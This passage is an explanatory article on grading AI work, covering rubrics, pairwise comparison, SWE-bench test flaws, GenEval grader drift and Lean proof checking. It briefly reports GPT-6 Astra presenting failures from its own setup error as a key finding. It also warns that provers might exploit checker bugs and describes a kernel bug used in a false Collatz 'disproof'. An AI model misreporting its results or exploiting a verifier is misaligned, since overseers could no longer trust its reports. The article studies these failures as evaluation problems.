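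Further revisions without labels removed what the model had learned. Opus deleted the open question from nearly every rubric because it considered the question vague. The rubric had caught all 12 reports that left out a weakness its author hadn't planned for, but after the deletion it caught three of them in one attempt and one in the other. A smaller Claude model kept the question but turned it into a fixed list of weaknesses, which can't catch the omission of a weakness that isn't listed.

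To work out which criteria were useful, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. If a report fails k criteria, each of them gets a share of 1/k. This is because, if someone adds the criteria to an empty rubric in random order, the first of those k changes the verdict to a fail, and each is equally likely to come first. A criterion's credit is the sum of its shares for flawed reports, and its blame is the sum for correct ones.

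A criterion can earn credit without being needed, because other criteria may also fail every report that it fails. It matters most when it is the only one to catch a flawed report. The models deleted 186 criteria during the revisions. Of these, 78 had been the only criterion to catch at least one flawed report, and only two had ever helped to reject a correct one.

Restricting the model to deleting or merging criteria was safe in the security task, though it may have lost a few points on a set of meeting and chat summaries. Asgari and colleagues also tried accepting or rejecting each edit separately. They froze criteria that came from people or from labelled examples, kept any criterion that was the only one to catch a known flaw, and rejected new criteria that known good reports failed. These rules kept nine of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality.

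### Who should write the criteria?

The gap between 95.8% and 4.2% probably has more to do with how well each rubric's author knew the intended standard than with whether the author was a person. The person who wrote the successful rubric knew which flaws the reports contained and what a correct report had to include, while Claude knew only the systems and some general instructions. Once Claude had seen 36 verdicts, it wrote a usable rubric.

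People who write criteria also overlook things. The hand-written criteria caught none of the 12 reports that omitted an unplanned weakness, because nobody had written a criterion for it.

Criteria for a specific task seem to work better than general ones. Dhole used HealthBench to test how well model judges could tell good health answers from bad ones under four conditions: no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many questions shared, or the physicians' criteria for the particular question. The judges were most accurate with the question-specific criteria. Good and bad answers often both met the broader criteria, which led to ties.

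The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. Dhole produced the bad answers by making a model follow criteria for unrelated questions, so those answers were likely to miss what the physicians had asked for. An answer that covers the right topics but gets one dosage wrong would be a harder test.

Dhole also had a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, write criteria for health questions. Without examples, its criteria were not much like the physicians'. They became more similar, and more useful for grading, when the model was first given human-written criteria for similar questions. So a team could have experts write rubrics for some of its tasks and give those to a model as examples for writing the rest.

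Having experts write everything takes a lot of time. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the first 150. They spent part of that time testing their own rubrics. To find false passes, they tried to get a passing score with a deliberately incomplete solution. Then they wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference one, to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it. Anyone can try the same two tests on a much smaller rubric.

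Filtering is a cheaper way to improve model-written criteria. For *Prosa*, GPT-5.2 was given three strong models' answers to each conversation and wrote 12,920 criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed 34.9% of them, including criteria that all 16 models passed or all 16 failed, and criteria on which the same judge gave different verdicts when run again. They also removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed.

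Using the remaining criteria, three model judges put all 16 models in the same order. They agreed on 14 of the 16 positions without the filter, and on only seven when they gave a single overall score from 1 to 10. Small yes/no questions therefore produced most of the improvement. The perfect agreement slightly overstates how stable the ranking is, because the filter removes criteria that contradict it.

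The average gap between neighbouring models also grew by 47%, mostly because removing criteria shrinks the denominator. A criterion that every model passes or every model fails doesn't separate them, but it still counts in the denominator. If all the removed criteria had been of this kind, the gap would have grown by 54%. Filtering can make a score easier to read, but the rubric will still lack any requirement its author forgot.

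People often discover those requirements while grading. In their 2024 project EvalGen, which Asgari and colleagues mention, Shankar and colleagues observed that people's criteria shifted as they graded, and called this "criteria drift". A person grading launch summaries might not think about names until they read in the tenth summary that "someone" will warn the retailers. If they then decide that a summary must name Tom, they have judged the first nine by a different standard.

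Deciding what counts as a yes before seeing any outputs can be hard, because people may not know what they want until they have seen some bad examples. They can use one batch of outputs to develop the criteria, then settle the wording and grade a new batch. If they change a criterion later, they need to regrade the older outputs before comparing scores.

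## What can an expert's overall judgement catch that a rubric misses?

A summary earns credit only for what the rubric's author thought to include. Suppose another model summarizes the product-launch meeting and adds its own warning: "Nobody has checked whether the packaging supplier can deliver by 17 March." This summary and a plainer one without the warning both meet all six of the colleague's criteria, so both score 100%, although the warning may be the most useful sentence in either.

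This problem is harder in exams, because an unforeseen answer can lose marks. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal writing, explains that German examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. Suppose a law exam gives four points for deciding whether a contract is valid and six for working out the compensation due under it. A candidate who argues convincingly that the contract is invalid has no reason to discuss compensation. If the examiner counts all ten points, this candidate can get at most 40%, but if only the first four count, the candidate can get full marks for much less work. Nagl concludes that examiners need a rule for such cases, and that unforeseen solutions should go to the examiner.

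Another objection to rubrics is that quality may not divide into parts that can be scored separately. A legal brief can be accurate in every paragraph and still spend most of its length on its weakest argument. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognize analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgement, but find them hard to list as criteria in advance.

One fundamental mistake can also outweigh everything the rubric rewards. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board, in which a model graded three model-written judgments. The grading model had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The criteria may not be the only cause of this gap, because a person might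 have applied them more strictly. Automatically failing any judgment with such an error might have helped, but nobody tested that.

### When experienced doctors scored lower than students

Medical schools faced this problem long before people began grading chatbots. In a common type of clinical exam, candidates interview actors who play patients. An examiner marks on a checklist which questions the candidate asks, and may also give a global rating, which is an overall judgement of the performance.

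*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared checklists with global ratings. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each conducted two 15-minute interviews. The experienced doctors scored significantly higher than both junior groups on the global ratings, but significantly lower on the checklists.

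The usual explanation is that experts collect information differently. A student works through a standard list of questions and earns a mark for each. An experienced doctor suspects a particular illness early and asks the few questions that would confirm or rule it out. The checklist measured thoroughness, which is a good sign in a student but a poor measure of expertise.

But the experiment doesn't prove that the global ratings were right. Participants gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The experienced doctors apparently needed fewer of the listed questions to diagnose about as accurately, but examiners may also have rewarded a confident manner.

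Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies that used both checklists and overall ratings in simulated medical tasks. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.76, and examiners agreed with one another about equally well on both. Checklists also separated trainees of different levels better than earlier work had suggested. Most of the studies covered surgery or endoscopy, where leaving out a step is more likely to be a mistake, so checklists probably underrate experts mainly in tasks where part of the skill is knowing which steps to skip.

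A similar reversal could happen with models. A team that bases its checklist on a weak model's work may require every intermediate step, because that model went wrong whenever it skipped one. A stronger model that needs fewer steps would then lose points. So if experts prefer a new model's work but its checklist score falls, the team should look at the failed criteria before concluding that the model is worse.

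### Thirty legal tasks graded both ways

*JudgmentBench* is the most direct test of whether lawyers judge model-written documents better with a rubric or by comparing them with each other. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include drafting objections to a subpoena and a closing checklist for a share purchase. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities including precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

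The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level, and either scored all three against an expert-written rubric or compared them in all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. Together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours.

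Yang and colleagues then pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task and checked whether the resulting order matched the intended one. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse, and random orders average 0. Comparisons scored 0.908 and rubrics 0.150, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.494 to 1.021 for the difference. The gap is easier to see in the number of tasks on which each method put two levels in the right order:

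| Intended order | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Tossing a coin would get about 15 right in each row, so the rubrics hardly helped. Making a comparison also took about 40% as long as scoring with a rubric.

The time saving depends on how many answers there are. With three answers there are only three pairs, so the lawyers made as many comparisons as they would have given scores. Ten answers would form 45 pairs, and at the study's median speeds, comparing them all would take 86 minutes, while scoring the ten answers would take 47. Organizers can save time by comparing only some pairs, but the resulting order is less certain.

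A correlation of 0.908 also doesn't mean that one lawyer can reliably pick the better of two answers. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each were right 68% of the time, a majority would be right about 94% of the time. That 68% is realistic for a single judgement. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check that the levels were distinguishable, it picked excellent over good answers 69 times out of 100 and good over intermediate ones 67 times.

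Pooling can't explain the gap between the methods, because the rubric scores were pooled too. Differences in strictness can't explain it either, because each lawyer who used the rubric scored all three levels, so a harsh marker would have lowered the scores for all three.

### What did the lawyers recognize?

The experiment's main weakness is that it created the three levels only through instructions in the prompt. The same model wrote every answer, and for tasks with documents it received the ten passages most similar to the task prompt. If the rubric required a fact from elsewhere in the documents, answers at all three levels would probably lack it. The instruction to be "excellent" may have changed how the model argued more than which required points it covered. If so, the rubric scores correctly showed little difference in content.

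Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may have left stylistic clues that lawyers could notice without engaging with the legal substance. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real draft can be thorough but unclear, and a rubric might do better on such a draft. Nagl adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues did rule out saturation as an explanation, because the lawyers' rubric scores covered the whole range.

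The results only weakly support the idea that comparison draws on unspoken expertise. Yang and colleagues found its advantage over rubrics more consistent among highly experienced lawyers. But lawyers with at least 20 years' experience recovered the intended order poorly even by comparison, with a correlation of 0.224. Those with 12 to 15 years reached 0.549 from a similar number of judgements. Each group had only seven lawyers, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The most senior lawyers may also have valued something other than what the prompts varied.

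GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern when it repeated the lawyers' work, with 0.421 for comparisons and −0.250 for rubrics. The negative figure is odd because it means the model's rubric scores reversed the intended order more often than they matched it, which makes it a little more plausible that the rubrics and the prompts were about different things.

Pooled comparisons still have better support than these rubrics for choosing between two ways of generating legal documents. The experiment didn't test whether a lawyer can tell if a particular document is safe to send to a client.

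### A contrary result from law exams

Nagl also reports a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four final exams at US law schools. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric. Having the model compare scripts in pairs, while still using the rubric, did no better than the rubric alone.

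The two studies addressed different questions. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared answers instead of using a rubric, while GPT-5 compared answers using a rubric. The studies also used different standards. A professor's grades probably reflect the same priorities as their rubric, which favours the rubric. Similarly, levels made by a general instruction may favour a general impression.

Whether rubrics or comparisons work well may depend mostly on how the answers differ. Students differ in which legal issues they notice, and a rubric records this directly. Three answers by the same model from the same passages may cover nearly the same issues but differ in how well they are argued. If so, rubrics should do well when outputs differ in content, and comparisons when they differ in execution. Researchers could test this by varying content and execution separately.

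Experts who grade without criteria also disagree a great deal. In 1968, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl gives the reliability of a single professor's grade as 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each script with a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. In another mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points among markers without a scheme and 2.94 among those with one. So an expert's overall grade may reflect a fault that no criterion covers, but it may also depend on which expert did the grading.

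Nagl discusses a compromise in which the examiner can award up to a tenth of the points for something the rubric doesn't cover, such as an unforeseen but sound solution, and must give a written reason. A colleague could use this to reward the warning about the packaging supplier. It wouldn't be enough for the Polish judgments, since deducting ten points from a score of 85 to 90 would still leave at least 75. For fundamental errors, an expert would need the power to reject the work, also with a written reason that others can check.

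### How comparisons become scores

Yang and colleagues turned the lawyers' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Suppose judges prefer model A to model B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B to C in 12 of 20. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. The formula multiplies these odds, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If the strengths have to add up to zero, they are 0.87 for A, −0.23 for B and −0.64 for C.

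Judges' choices across all the pairs rarely fit the model exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make those choices most likely. The model also assumes that one number is enough to describe each competitor. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices. This might happen with three legal memos if each is best on a different quality.

The formula also shows why a ranking, like a single comparison, can't establish that an output is good. The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to every strength leaves them unchanged. Yang and colleagues made the strengths add up to zero because the comparisons don't determine their overall level. Three bad summaries could therefore get the same strengths as three excellent ones.

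Each model's strength also depends on which other models are compared. If a weaker model D is added, and C beats it with odds of 3 to 1, A's strength rises from 0.87 to 1.30 although A's outputs haven't changed. Nagl objects to pairwise grading in exams partly because a student's grade should not depend on the rest of the class.

A win rate has a fixed point of reference when the model competes against work of known quality. In *GDPval*, experts compare the model's work with a human professional's. The win rate still isn't a pass rate, because a model can lose to an outstanding professional with work that any client would accept, or win 60% of comparisons and make dangerous mistakes in the other 40%. The graders in *GDPval* also often considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness, so a win may come from better presentation.

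*GDPval* presents the win rate as a measure with no upper limit, because stronger models could replace the professionals as the baseline. The test would still be useful for ranking models, but a 50% win rate would then mean equal to the baseline model instead of equal to a professional. To keep measuring models against professionals, testers would have to continue comparing some outputs with the professionals' work.

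### Would Epoch AI accept the work?

The research group Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* describes an early trial in which staff researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. Claude Opus 4.5's article about some data looked fine on the surface but was "off" in many ways, including its style and facts. Ho said he would rather rewrite it from scratch.

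In October 2026, Epoch AI turned this into a larger test by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score is the share of rubric items it meets, using the items on which Epoch AI would evaluate an employee, and 100% means that Epoch AI could hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%.

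In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again reported on six models, including newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

Using an overall standard alongside the rubric is useful here because a score of 65% alone could suggest that the models had done about two thirds of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every October task if a person had submitted it. They suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easier items. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

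Noticing the faults often took experience. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report would have passed a check for whether it stated a key finding, but a researcher would see that the finding came from a mistake in the setup. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into one chart that it no longer communicated effectively, even if each item was accurate and relevant.

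Hong found similar weaknesses in November. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

How close the models seem depends partly on which standard is used. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but below the level Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Both standards come from one small organization, which applied them to a small number of tasks.

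The choice of tasks makes the models look less capable, too. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, that selection partly explains why no model meets the standard on any remaining task. Counting the dropped tasks separately would show how much of the job the models have already taken over.

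## When can a test, an object detector or a proof checker give the verdict?

A short script can check whether the launch summary has fewer than 60 words. It takes almost no computing power, and it is as accurate on the thousandth summary as on the first. But the team wanted a summary that people could rely on, and a word count is very weak evidence of that. Before a program can give a verdict, someone has to replace the question people care about with one the program can compute. Software tests, object detectors and proof checkers differ a lot in how closely the replacement matches the original question.

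### Running a project's own tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known automated test of whether models can repair real software. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer had already solved it with a change that the project's maintainers merged, or accepted into the official code. The same change also updated the project's tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result.

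The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A script applies the patch and then runs two groups of tests:

- tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, which show whether the patch solves the problem (at least one per issue)
- tests that passed both before and after the fix, which show whether the patch breaks anything else (a median of 51 per issue)

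The all-must-pass rule applies to both groups together.

A maintainer who reads the patch considers things the tests don't cover. The code may be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or fail in a situation nobody wrote a test for.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026 the evaluation group METR published a study of how often this matters. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had screened for unfair tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing who or what had written it.

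The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average.

Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Some of the maintainers' objections were about style, but they also found patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

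The adjustment is sensible but rough, because it assumes that a fussy maintainer rejects good AI patches as often as good human ones. METR also warns that reviewers may have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse. The 68% shows that a maintainer's rejection doesn't prove that the code is bad. On average, the reviewers thought the human patches were about 90% of the way to being ready to merge.

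METR concludes only that a test score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. The study covered one benchmark, and the reviewers worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

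There was also weak evidence that the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is far too uncertain to show a trend.

### Tests that reject good code

METR's reviewers looked mostly at patches that had passed, so they were well placed to find false passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that started from failures, covering 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject working code.

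In one task, the model must make a diagram tool show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original developer created but the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests.

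OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and flawed tests may have caused many of them. The flawed tasks and the failures don't match exactly, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training and could pass tests that were otherwise nearly impossible.

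METR found far fewer false fails. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrong rejection on only one issue. But most of METR's models were weaker, and a weak model fails mainly because its code is wrong. As models improve, those failures disappear and the unfair ones remain, so strict tests that mattered little for one generation of models can be the main reason the next one loses points.

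### Strict and lax tests in SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

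An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks, so any flaws the filter missed would raise these totals.

Some tests were too strict because they required a particular way of writing the code, and others enforced requirements missing from the task description. Both problems produce false fails, as does a description that points the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too lax, covering so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the researchers and their agents did so for only 4.1%.

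Strict tests lower a score and lax ones raise it, so the total can look plausible even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If all the broken tasks had rejected correct solutions, the best possible score would have been about 70%. The best model actually scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from lax tests, or it may have guessed or memorized details missing from the task descriptions.

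Tests that are too lax are probably harder to notice than tests that are too strict, because a developer whose model fails has a reason to look at the test, while few people investigate a pass.

### How a detector grades a picture

A picture can't be run like code, so an automated grader has to recognize what is in it. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, built such a grader from existing vision models. Their test, usually written GenEval, has 553 simple prompts that follow templates, such as "a photo of a red bus and a blue bench". The grader works in steps:

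1. An object detector draws a box and an outline around each object, names it and gives a confidence. The detector learned from photographs of 80 everyday kinds of object. The grader normally ignores detections with a confidence below 0.3, but raises this to 0.9 for counting, because the detector tends to report extra objects when there are several of the same kind.
2. If the prompt specifies a position, the grader compares the centres of the two boxes. They have to be a minimum distance apart before one object counts as above or to the left of the other.
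3. If the prompt specifies a colour, the grader crops the picture to the object and paints the background grey. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, then compares captions such as "a photo of a red bus" and "a photo of a blue bus". The best-fitting caption determines the colour.
4. The picture passes only if every element is right.

A bus with melted wheels can pass GenEval if the detector still recognizes it as a bus. The bakery couldn't use GenEval for its poster, because candles aren't among the 80 kinds of object it detects and it only tests counts up to four.

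Within these limits, the grader was good when it came out. On 1,200 images, it agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between people. Ghosh and colleagues knew some of its weaknesses. The detector made mistakes on clip art and on overlapping objects of the same kind, and an object with holes could get the wrong colour because the background showed through.

### How GenEval drifted

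Kamath and colleagues checked the grader again in 2025, while preparing GenEval 2. They took images from eight models released between 2022 and 2025, and made a further set for six of them with rewritten, more detailed prompts. Three people judged each image, which produced 23,226 annotations. These are the scores with the original prompts:

| Image model | People's score | GenEval's score | Score if 17% of verdicts were always wrong |
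|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 65% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 78% |

GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points below it for Gemini. This growing gap between a fixed automated grader and human judgement is called grader drift.

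The last column shows that much of the drift could have happened even if the grader's error rates had never changed. It assumes that the grader wrongly rejects 17% of good images and wrongly accepts 17% of bad ones, in line with its 83% agreement at release. If p is the share of good images, then

GenEval's score = 0.83p + 0.17(1 − p)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, false fails would remove about 7 points and false passes would add about 10, so they nearly cancel. For Gemini, false fails would remove about 16 points and false passes would add only 1, because Gemini produces hardly any bad images. Even a perfect model would score 83% because of false fails.

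This calculation comes within 4 points of every score in the table, but it is only a rough estimate because the two error rates may not have been equal. It fits less well for the rewritten prompts, where Qwen-Image scored nearly 8 points higher than predicted.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in the images, which the old detector and CLIP can no longer judge reliably. That must be part of the explanation, because GenEval put Qwen-Image 6 points ahead of Gemini while people put Gemini slightly ahead, and error rates that were the same for both models could not reverse their ranking. The rule for positions is probably one source of error. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the suitcase's box may lie mostly inside the table's box, so the grader rejects the picture for too much overlap.

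The drift also hid the fact that GenEval was saturated. With rewritten prompts, people scored Gemini at 96.7%, but the automated score was 82.1%. Anyone who saw only the automated score would have thought that nearly a fifth of these simple pictures were still wrong. Papers on new image models often reported gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, which is much smaller than the grader's error.

### What a proof checker verifies

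Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to this part of Lean, explains that the software that searches for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated because it has to write the result in a simple language that a separate program can verify.

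A correct proof checker's yes stays reliable when provers improve, because its kernel applies the same rules to a student's exercise and to a proof by the strongest model. Fluent writing can hide a false step from a human reader but not from the kernel, which checks the last line of a very long proof as thoroughly as the first.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 depended on this. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero), which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

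On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

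Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on a powerful computer.

### What people still have to read

Somebody still had to check that the theorem in those files was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats what the theorem means as a separate question.

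The meaning of the formal statement was unusually easy to check because the statement is very short. It is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. So people had fixed the standard before the proof existed, and experts in number theory had examined it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's files proved exactly that statement.

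Small mistakes in a formal statement can change its meaning completely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, so the kernel would never accept a proof of that version. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Xena examined a large release of mathematics by OpenAI and found that for around 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary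 from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. According to the Xena blog, understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

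Mathematicians may still want to understand why a valid proof works. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The checkers established that the hypothesis is true, but people still have to work out which ideas make the proof succeed.

### Bugs in the checker

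The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that could make it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one of them, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called comparator.

Ramana Kumar discovered a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and exploited it in a published AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. Nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language, didn't have this bug. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a single malicious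 proof could exploit different bugs in both checkers, as Kumar had shown.

However good a prover gets at mathematics, it can't get a false proof past a sound checker. But a checker can have bugs, and a prover that gets better at finding them might exploit them. This is a good reason to treat unread AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, as Lean's manual does. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers on an exported copy that couldn't run any code. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

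### Full specifications and proxies

A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis fully specifies what the proof checker has to decide. If the statement expresses the hypothesis correctly and the checker works, a yes means the hypothesis is true for every zero, including those nobody will ever compute. SWE-bench's tests and GenEval's bounding boxes are proxies. They measure something that usually accompanies a good output but can occur without it.

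A proxy's accuracy depends on the outputs it judges. Ghosh and colleagues measured their 83% on images from two models of the time and on pictures retrieved from the web. The measurement was sound for those images, but it couldn't guarantee the grader's accuracy on Gemini's. Likewise, the same test suite can be too strict for one programmer's solution and too lenient for another's, depending on how each solves the problem.

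A specification can sometimes state everything a program must do. For a program that sorts a list, it would require the output to be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Both requirements are necessary, since a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the first. Ordinary tests would try the program on a few lists, while a formal proof could cover every possible list. But few requests are this precise. Nobody has a formal definition of a readable patch, or of a diagram that displays types helpfully.

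One piece of work can need both kinds of check. In the colleague's rubric for the launch meeting, a script can fully check whether the summary is shorter than 60 words. It can also search for "17 March", but a match is only a proxy for reporting the date correctly, because the false sentence "The team rejected 17 March" also contains it. No simple script can detect whether the summary invents a decision, so many teams use a language model for that check.

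## How far can a language model be trusted to apply a rubric?

A model judge can check the launch summary for an invented decision only if it also receives the meeting transcript. It then has to find the passage about the budget and work out that the team postponed the decision. Checking that the summary gives the launch date as 17 March is much easier, because the judge only has to read the summary. Most of the evidence on model judges is consistent with this difference in difficulty.

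### One grading call

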